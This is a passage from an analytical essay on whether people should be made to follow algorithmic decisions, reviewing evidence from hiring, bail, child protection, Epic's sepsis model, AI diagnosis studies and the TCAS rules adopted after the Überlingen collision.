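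Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. People hired by managers at the 10th percentile for exceptions stayed about 15% longer than those hired by managers at the 90th, even after the researchers adjusted for location and the mix of applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made the most should have hired the best workers.

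Some green and yellow applicants whom managers passed over were hired by the same firm in a later month, so the researchers could compare them with the people chosen ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. The contrast with red applicants was clearer, with passed-over greens staying about 14% longer than the reds whom managers had preferred, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The comparison may overstate how long passed-over applicants would stay, because it includes only those whom a manager eventually hired.

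The data also didn't record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined would appear to have ignored the test. The pattern held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this should happen less often. Output per hour, recorded for about a quarter of the workers, showed no sign that managers were choosing faster workers who happened to leave early.

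The study is good evidence that these managers made too many exceptions, but not that every exception was a mistake. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, which made it hard for them to learn. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's own impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs. They cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals detected quality that CVs and other measurable facts did not reveal.

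### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm, and the few who did better

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses the selective label problem directly. It uses 37,855 bail cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where 62 judges received a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. By law, the judges were to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, which largely removes the omitted payoff problem. The judges jailed 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

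A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

ΔMⱼ = Mⱼ − Mₛ₍ⱼ₎

Mⱼ is the share of defendants released by judge j who went on to commit misconduct. Mₛ₍ⱼ₎ is what that share would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of defendants, starting with those it scored as least risky. A positive difference (Mⱼ > Mₛ₍ⱼ₎) means the judge ranked defendants less accurately than the algorithm did.

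The second figure includes people whom the judge jailed. Angelova and colleagues could estimate it because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. In an invented example, judges who released 80% of defendants below a certain score saw misconduct in 12% of those released, while judges who released 90% saw it in 14%. Extending that line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group. The result depends on the line continuing as expected, but the researchers got similar answers with several other ways of drawing it. Without random assignment, they could have concluded very little, because assuming the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant would have put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%.

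Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The original working paper had not been peer reviewed, but Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

The better judges were similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who were similar on the facts the algorithm used.

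The better judges and the others seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not use. The researchers trained a second algorithm to predict each group's release decisions from the recorded facts alone. This gave them a copy of the judges without their extra information, much like the formulas Goldberg built from psychologists' judgements. The better judges outperformed their copy, so the extra information was helping them. The others did worse than their copy, so they would have made better decisions by sticking to their usual response to the recorded facts.

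Angelova and colleagues identified some reasons for the differences between judges. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors that court staff had noted. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable drop in misconduct. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay.

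The bail study is the strongest evidence in any of these settings for requiring operators to follow an algorithm, but the judges had unusually little information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and was held by video link. The typical judge asked the defendant no questions. A nurse at the bedside can examine the patient, so her overrides may be better than the judges' were, although the bail study is not evidence of that.

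Medicine has some comparable evidence on written guidelines. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues (2021) of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and many physicians chose when to depart from them no better than at random. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. This finding does not establish that they were better off for it.

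### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

Allegheny County's child protection tool, discussed earlier, provided a rare chance to see what operators do when a system is known to have been wrong. Call workers at the county's hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the tool, which searches the county's records on everyone named in a report. It estimates each child's risk of removal from home and the chance that somebody will report the family again. It converts these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest one for any child in the report.

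If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves. If the score is below 18, the worker decides alone.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that certain database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with the scores workers saw. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

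The workers had evidence besides the score. They could open the underlying records, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, credits this access with helping them make better decisions. They also heard the call. If a family's true risk was low, the caller probably described something less alarming, so a worker may have reached the right decision without noticing that the score was wrong.

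De-Arteaga and colleagues use the corrected score as their standard, so they don't need to know what happened to children whose cases nobody investigated. As a result, the study can show only whether workers compensate for bad data, not whether they improve on the tool when it is working properly, as it was for the bail judges. Bad data is still a serious problem for compelled deference, because under a rule with no overrides, every faulty score would have determined a decision.

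Overrides can also change who bears the errors. At the same hotline, the gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children would have been 20% under the tool alone, but the workers' decisions narrowed it to 9% (Cheng and colleagues, 2022, cited in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). In Kentucky, by contrast, judges overrode the recommended default to set harsher bail more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

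### Accepting a wrong output

The hotline workers did not correct every faulty score, and other research has found operators accepting mistakes they might have caught. In the prescribing experiment described earlier, people missed more errors when the software issued no alert than when they had no software. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly severe.

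In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), summarised by Lee and colleagues, people who monitored an automated system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. This is troubling because monitors are supposed to intervene more often on those recommendations.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are less worried about the courts. They find no evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, because judges often override them and the scores in Virginia lost influence over time. But judges who override often can still override the wrong cases. The weaker bail judges did this and left the algorithm's mistakes in place.

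Operators' decisions also depend on how the system presents its output. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases and not in others. A recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, beyond any effect of the prediction itself. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge may expect less blame for releasing someone who reoffends if the system had recommended leniency.

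Lee and colleagues tested a score that came without a recommendation at a highly selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications, and no score admitted or eliminated anybody automatically. The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy from slightly different years of data. The models gave different scores to 73% of the applicants, and officers were shown one of the two scores at random. If officers relied heavily on the score, applicants shown with the higher one should have benefited.

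Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant (P = .21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference to the officers' decisions, and that their data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But an effect of that size would still matter, because when only 4% of applicants get in, an extra percentage point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter.

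The experiment also can't distinguish officers who ignored the scores from officers who used them but treated small differences as unimportant. It doesn't show whether the officers chose well either, because both models used the university's past decisions to predict which applicants it would admit, so there was no independent standard for a right choice.

### Operator and system together against either alone

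Giving people a more accurate system usually improves their decisions by less than its accuracy would suggest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which participants predicted misconduct with or without an algorithm's advice. Participants with the advice did better than those without it, but clearly worse than the algorithm alone. In another experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

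Angelova and colleagues report that a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that showing radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not make them more accurate on average unless they also received contextual information. A later true-or-false experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also found little gain from combining human and AI judgment, since people who saw the AI's probability were barely more accurate than the AI alone.

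The most rigorous test in a real court found no significant benefit from giving judges a risk score. This was the first randomised field trial of such a score, reported in papers that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi date to 2023 and 2025, and it covered 1,891 cases. Judges made some decisions with the Public Safety Assessment, a score built from nine facts about the defendant, and others without it. Judges who had the score followed it 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it.

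In that trial, the score alone misclassified defendants more often than the judges did, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who did not need it. Forcing the judges to follow it would have made their decisions worse. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, however, forcing most judges to follow the algorithm would have improved decisions. The two courts used different tools, and another court cannot predict from either result whether forcing its judges to follow its own tool would help.

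Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared the decisions of New York judges with the predictions of a machine-learning model that the judges never saw. They estimated that releasing defendants according to the model's predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. The judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants, whom they tended to release if the current charge was minor. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve, and found that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing their decisions where those mistakes occurred improved outcomes, but whether replacing all decisions would help depended on how one weighed crime against jailing.

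These findings favour limiting discretion in particular kinds of case. But they come almost entirely from tasks that involve predicting what someone will do, which De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish from diagnosis. They note that researchers have mostly found people too reluctant to follow systems that predict behaviour, as in hiring and bail, and too willing to follow them in diagnostic work, as in cockpits and hospitals. Nurses and dispatchers are diagnosing, since the patient either has the condition now or does not. The hiring and bail studies may therefore overstate how often nurses and dispatchers would override a correct alert and understate how often they would accept a wrong one.

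### What predicts good overriding

The evidence from the bail judges suggests that experience is a poor way for employers to predict whom to trust with an override. The number of overrides is also an unreliable predictor. Hiring managers who overrode more often tended to get worse results, but the number of overrides did not distinguish good judges from bad ones.

A track record would be better, but it takes a very long time to build. Even with an average of about 610 cases per bail judge, Angelova and colleagues could not reliably say how any one judge compared with the algorithm. They could estimate only the share of judges who beat it. The Copenhagen dispatchers each saw far fewer alerts than that, so a call centre has no realistic way to identify its best dispatchers and let only them override the algorithm.

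Operators did comparatively well where they could check the records behind a score, as at the Allegheny hotline, and badly where they never learned how their choices turned out, as in the hiring firms. In the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, over-reliance is more common when tasks are complex or time is short, and less common among people who have to account for their decisions. Employers can change most of these conditions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) argues that a judge's tendency to follow a score depends on how the study is set up, though most studies assume it is fixed. If so, an operator who overrides well during a trial may do worse once the rules around her change.

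Written reasons for overrides can reveal gaps in a protocol, and they may also be the best guide to which overrides to trust. An employer can pool the reasons from all its operators, so it will have enough cases to judge a common reason much sooner than it could judge any one operator. To learn which reasons are good, it needs to see some outcomes that it would normally miss. A hospital could assign cases to operators at random and order a confirming test for a sample of the patients whose alerts they overrode. The bail court could already act on Angelova and colleagues' finding by telling its judges that an out-of-state address is a poor reason to jail someone whom the algorithm would release.

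## Does higher measured accuracy justify trust in the case at hand?

Advocates of mandates start from the premise that the system errs less often than the operator. An employer learns this from a test that used particular patients and one definition of error, and compared the system with one group of people. The operator has to act on a single patient, often in another hospital and some years later, so the test result can be correct and still be a poor guide to what she should do.

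### From an average to a disputed case

Higher accuracy does guarantee something about disagreements. Suppose that all errors are equally bad. Let g be the system's lead in accuracy and d the share of cases in which exactly one of the two, operator or system, is right. The system is then right in this fraction of those cases:

1/2 + g / (2d)

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the system's lead in accuracy (g) is 10 points and it disagrees with the operator on 20% of cases (d), so it is right in three-quarters of the disagreements. A more accurate system is always right in more than half of them. But if the two disagreed on half of all cases, a system with the same lead would be right in only 60% of the disagreements. An employer who knows only the lead therefore does not know how often the system is right when it and the operator disagree.

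The average over disputes can also hide large differences between them. Suppose that in 30 of the 200 disputes the operator can name a fact that the system never received, and that she is right in 25 of those. If the system is right in 145 of the other 170, it is still right in three-quarters of all disputes, yet she should override it in those 30 and defer in the rest. A patient belongs to many groups at once, and the system's record differs from group to group. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which group's record to use the reference class problem.

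### What a false alert costs

Different kinds of error are rarely equally bad. On the calls the Copenhagen model processed, the published rates imply that it recognised about 83 more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did and raised about 3,700 more false alarms. Whether that makes it more accurate depends on how many extra false alarms are acceptable for each additional arrest recognised.

The condition given earlier for disputed alerts comes from a calculation of average harm. If an alert has probability p of being true, acting on it prevents pb of harm on average and causes (1 − p)c, where b is the harm prevented by acting on a true alert and c is the harm caused by acting on a false one. Acting therefore prevents more harm than it causes, on average, only if b / c exceeds (1 − p) / p, the number of false alerts per true alert. In Copenhagen, that threshold was about 4.6 for all alerts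 and 28 for disputed ones.

The benefit b is smaller than the harm of the disease, because acting often fails to prevent that harm. Suppose that recognising an arrest raises the patient's chance of survival by five percentage points. Following 29 disputed alerts then saves 0.05 lives on average and causes 28 needless responses. Following them does more good than harm as long as fewer than one needless response in 560 leads to a death elsewhere, for instance by delaying an ambulance. A service could check that against its own records.

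The threshold of 28 is unreliable for two reasons. Blomberg and colleagues drew its two counts from different sets of calls, and they counted arrests by whether the dispatcher recognised them but false alerts by whether the patient got a full response. Some of the 54 patients whose arrests dispatchers missed may have got a full response anyway, so the ratio may overstate how many dispatches would have changed if dispatchers had followed the alerts.

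The threshold is higher for CPR instructions. Dispatchers raised only about 680 false alarms of their own across all the processed calls, so in at least 3,600 of the 4,283 false alerts the dispatcher did not think the heart had stopped. That is about 67 such alerts for each of the 54 missed arrests. A duty to send vehicles is therefore easier to defend than a duty to start compressions on the same alert, unless the dispatcher may first check that the patient isn't awake.

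### The Epic Sepsis Model

A well-documented gap between advertised and measured accuracy concerns a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

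*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model issued alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. About 12% of its alerts were correct.

Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said the developers had in essence built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it, though he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

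A nurse gains little from a prediction that arrives once doctors are already treating the patient. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such late predictions, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis (antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test).

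In the Becker's article *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Jenna Wiens, the study's senior author, suggested that some of the model's data reflected clinicians' suspicions of sepsis. Epic replied that other organisations had studied the model in different workflows and published good results for patients. Early scores use less data, which probably explains some of the drop in accuracy.

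This matters for a mandate because an order to treat changes care only where clinicians have not already acted. Wong and colleagues reported that, in the 2021 test, only 183 of the patients with true alerts had sepsis that staff had not treated promptly with antibiotics. There were about 6,100 false alerts. An order to give antibiotics on every alert could therefore have meant up to 33 needless courses for each of those 183 patients, or fewer if some of the falsely flagged patients were already getting antibiotics.

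Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses Sepsis-3, a newer consensus definition of sepsis. Becker's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that this definition did not exist when Epic built the first version. Hospitals can also tune the new version to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested tuned versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version beat the old one at every site. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only scores from before clinicians' first orders, so Epic seems to have largely repaired the worst flaw. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

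Most of the new version's alerts are still false, and the proportion depends on how researchers count. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran an untuned copy at three hospitals around Boston without showing staff the scores. The usual way to measure accuracy takes one score per stay: the highest in the hours just before onset for patients who develop sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. A nurse can't choose scores this way because she doesn't know in advance who will develop sepsis or when. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers assessed the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them.

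| Test | Version | Scores counted | AUC | Positive predictive value | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | Before onset | 0.63 | 12% | 7 |
| Michigan, 2018–20 | 1 | Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 5 |
| Michigan, 2018–20 | 1 | Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 19 |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 2, tuned | One result per visit | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% | 3–7 |
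| Boston area, 2024 | 2, untuned | One result per stay | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Boston area, 2024 | 2, untuned | Hour by hour | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

The values in the last column are also the thresholds for b / c. For a lactate test, the ratio could exceed 24 quite easily, since the test requires only a blood draw. It might not exceed 7 for a large volume of fluid given to a patient with failing kidneys.

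Hospitals can mute further alerts on a patient for some hours after the first, and the four-system study recommends doing so to save staff time. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting for eight hours cut the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53 in their data, apparently because an early false alert silenced later ones just as sepsis was developing. The recommendation can still hold if the only aim is to save time, but a hospital that mutes alerts needs to test the system with muting on before requiring staff to follow it.

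### Moving a system to another hospital

At a fixed sensitivity and specificity, a larger share of alerts are true where the condition is more common. In the four-system study, however, a smaller share were true at Michigan than at MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland, although sepsis was more common at Michigan. After exclusions, 4.1% of visits at Michigan and 1.8% at MetroHealth involved sepsis, while 13% and 20% of alerts were true. Specificity was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth. Michigan's patients were sicker, and many sick patients resemble sepsis patients without having sepsis. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 visits, where the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses.

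Alert thresholds don't transfer between hospitals either. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. A hospital chain that required nurses everywhere to act on scores above 25 would impose quite different duties in the two places.

Patients vary within a hospital too. In the Boston data, at a threshold of 25, the model flagged about 32% of the patients over 69 who did not develop sepsis, but under 1% of the patients younger than 34 who did not develop it. It missed about two-thirds of the younger patients who did. Nurses on a geriatric ward and a maternity ward would therefore have very different reasons to trust an alert, even though they would see the same published AUC.

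The published accuracy does not apply to some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the four-system study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

Accuracy can also change where a system is already in use. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the news site STAT in which the predictive value of Epic's algorithm dropped significantly over time. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* explains that this can happen even if nobody alters the algorithm, and mentions proposals to monitor such systems after release, as regulators do with drugs.

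### Sepsis that nobody treated

Bail researchers could not see what jailed defendants would have done if released. Sepsis researchers have a related problem, because the Sepsis-3 criteria in the four-system study count a patient as septic only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. If a nurse overrides an alert, nobody treats the patient, and the patient dies of sepsis, the alert will be recorded as false and the override as correct.

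The definition can also inflate the system's measured accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient who is deteriorating for some other reason, and those orders help the patient meet the criteria for sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but point out that sepsis rates at the four sites did not change after the new version was introduced.

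Neither bias matters much when staff accept an alert, but both are serious when staff dispute it, because the recorded outcome then depends on who won the dispute. The Copenhagen trial largely avoids this problem because its outcomes came from a national registry of cardiac arrests, so an arrest could count whether or not the dispatcher had recognised it.

### Tests against physicians

Newer AI systems compare better with clinicians than these alerts do. A study in *Science* in April 2026 compared o1, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, with two experienced physicians on real emergency cases from a Boston hospital. The study covered 76 patients, and the graders did not know which diagnoses came from the model (Divya, 2026, *AI vs Doctors*). At the first assessment, the model named the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 50% to 55% for the physicians (Rock-Torcivia,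 2026, *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*). With more data, the model scored 82% and the physicians scored 70% to 79%.

The result is impressive because the records were as messy as those hospitals keep. In one case described in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), a patient with a clot in the lung got worse, and the medical team suspected the medication was failing. The model correctly pointed to the patient's history of lupus, which can inflame the heart.

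But the physicians in the comparison worked from the same written data as the model. A doctor in an emergency department can also look at the patient, listen to her breathing and ask another question, and she would base an override on what she learned. The test therefore removed much of her advantage in disputed cases. It also scored diagnoses, and an accurate diagnosis doesn't settle what to do next. Adam Rodman, one of the study's authors, thought the model would be unlikely to do as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Nobody involved thought the findings supported replacing doctors.

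A system's measured advantage also depends on whom it is compared with. In *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, Revell (October 2026) reported that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. A general physician would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier Microsoft paper, raises this point and discusses whether researchers should compare AI with single doctors or with whole hospital teams. An employer considering a mandate should compare the system with whoever would otherwise make the decision, including any colleagues that person would consult.

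### Reliability without an explanation

Some philosophers think a clinician may trust a system's output without knowing how the system reached it, as long as the system has passed good tests in the hospital where it is used. Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has always worked this way, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In a passage quoted in *Putting explainable AI in context*, he writes that "careful empirical validation of an intervention's practical merits is the most important task". He thinks patients suffer when people put explanations ahead of validation.

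In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reach a similar conclusion about belief using reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On their account, a physician can have good reason to believe an opaque system's result if experts have validated the system, checked that it is robust and seen it succeed before. But they add that a justified belief is not enough to justify acting, because the physician still has to deliberate about what is desirable for the patient. Their argument therefore supports trusting a proven system, but not a rule that physicians must follow it without that deliberation.

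Critics reply that such systems detect correlations, which may break down in new conditions. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, used antibiotics as a predictor. Anyone who saw "antibiotics ordered" at the top of a list of reasons for an alert would have realised that the alert reflected the doctor's own opinion. London could answer that researchers exposed the flaw by testing the model on earlier scores, and that they could not have learned from an explanation alone how much it reduced the model's accuracy.

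Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that developers can in principle replace any opaque model with an interpretable one. If so, hospitals would not have to choose between reliability and explanation. London objects that interpretable models often take far longer to train. The dispute is partly empirical, and the answer may differ between a sepsis score built from a few dozen measurements and a model that processes speech.

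Explanations added after the fact are less helpful than they seem for judging whether to trust a particular output. Popular tools estimate how much each input contributed to the output, but *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* points out that this does not establish causes, and that such explanations may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. If a plausible list of contributing inputs appears just as readily beside false alerts as true ones, it gives a nurse no good reason to trust an alert more.

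Clinicians are divided. In *Building a house without foundations*, an interview study on AI in intensive care across 24 countries, one physician said that everybody would be happy with a black box that worked, but not once it stopped working or people used it for cases it was not meant for. Another compared AI to the monitors that anaesthetists use during surgery, which use a patented method to turn brain activity into a single number. This physician added that a good anaesthetist can look at the raw brain trace and form an opinion.

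That comparison suggests that an operator can rely on the number without knowing the formula, provided she can tell when the number might not apply to her patient. For a sepsis alert, this means knowing which inputs the system used, how recent they were and which patients its developers left out of the tests. *Putting explainable AI in context* calls for "institutional explanations", which give staff the reasons for relying on a system in their own setting. A validation report from their own hospital would be a large part of such an explanation, and would justify following the system in general. The list of inputs would help a nurse recognise the exceptions.

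### The evidence that a mandate would need

Good accuracy figures do not show that patients benefit. The Copenhagen alerts were more sensitive than the dispatchers but changed very little. By contrast, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (Siwicki) describes a study at MetroHealth in which the much-criticised first version of Epic's model led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes, without more harm from excess antibiotics or fluids. However, the study tested alerts, not a requirement to follow them.

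A hospital that wanted to require nurses to follow an alert system could first run it with the alerts hidden from them. Nurses would record what they would do for each patient, and the hospital would compare their decisions with the alerts. It would then order a confirming test for a random sample of the disagreements. The sample would have to include cases where the nurse was worried and the system issued no alert, because otherwise the hospital could not judge whether to make nurses hold back when there is no alert.

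The sample would have to be large. If 15 of 500 disputed alerts were true, the estimate of p would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8% to 4.9%. The threshold for b / c could then be anywhere from about 19 to 54. That may be precise enough to justify a mandatory blood test, but it is much too imprecise to decide whether nurses must give a treatment that sometimes kills. Splitting the 500 by ward, age or the nurse's reason for disagreeing would leave only a handful of true alerts in each group. Several hospitals would probably have to pool their results, after checking that the model performs similarly in all of them.

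The hospital could then choose wards at random where staff must follow the alerts, let staff on the other wards override them, and count deaths, complications and delays to other patients in both groups. Both groups would see the same alerts, so any difference would come from the obligation to follow them. The hospital would have reason to repeat the silent comparison after a software update, a new threshold or a change in the patients admitted.

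## What happened where following was enforced

Some organisations have made people follow a system's output without waiting for evidence of that kind. For more than twenty years, aviation regulators have required pilots to obey collision warnings. Two hospitals in Philadelphia tested a software block on a dangerous pair of drugs, but a review board stopped the trial after six months. Former employees of a large American insurer say it pressed staff to keep the length of patients' care close to an algorithm's forecast, and the insurer is defending a lawsuit.

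### Coordinated commands in the air

Most airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic controllers. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, tracks their distance and altitude, and estimates how soon they will be closest. If that moment is near, a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready for a possible manoeuvre. If the danger remains, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", and the pilot has about five seconds to begin the manoeuvre.

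When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems exchange data to coordinate their commands. Once one has selected a descent, the other selects a climb. Each command therefore depends on the other crew obeying theirs. If a pilot descends against a command to climb while the other crew obeys its command to descend, both aircraft will be descending.

Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a Russian Tupolev was carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives records that TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, commanded the Boeing to descend at 21:34:56, and that the Boeing's autopilot was switched off about two seconds later. TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb. AIN's *German collision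 was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) recounts that a Swiss controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend at almost the same time. He repeated the instruction 14 seconds later, and the crew acknowledged it and followed it. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev's crew were under no clear rule to follow TCAS. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German accident investigators, the BFU, found the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) regulations ambiguous. National regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. The TCAS Pilot's Guide called the system a "back-up" to controllers, which a crew could take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority. Under American rules, however, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS, as the pilot James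 Albright (2012) points out in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*.

The BFU concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller's instruction might also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev could have passed beneath it. But the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. The controller did not know what TCAS had commanded, and the BFU recommended sending TCAS advisories to controllers automatically.

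A similar conflict had occurred in Japan in January 2001, when a trainee controller's instruction contradicted TCAS and two airliners carrying 677 people nearly collided. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision.

According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, ICAO amended its regulations in November 2003 so that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. The BFU had wanted ICAO to require pilots to follow advisories whatever the controller said, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. FlightGlobal reports that the BFU considered TCAS a last line of defence whose design allowed no response to a resolution advisory except following it.

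A pilot need not follow a TCAS resolution advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching terrain take priority over advisories. TCAS is also designed to give no resolution advisories very close to the ground. Controllers must stop directing an aircraft's flight path once its pilot reports an advisory.

Pilots still don't comply every time. Studies of radar data have found crews responding late, manoeuvring too gently and sometimes moving the wrong way. Some misunderstood the command "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which meant to climb or descend more slowly, and did the opposite. The designers dealt with noncompliance partly by changing the system. A later version of TCAS replaced that command with "level off, level off" and was better able to reverse its commands when one aircraft moved the wrong way. Airbus has gone further, starting with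 the A380, by offering an autopilot mode that flies the advisory itself, which removes the pilot's delay but also an occasion for manual flying.

Nobody has tested the duty to obey in a randomised trial, and other safety changes followed the accident. The BFU made 21 recommendations, including more staff for the Zurich control centre. The argument for the duty is mainly that both crews need to act on the same plan.

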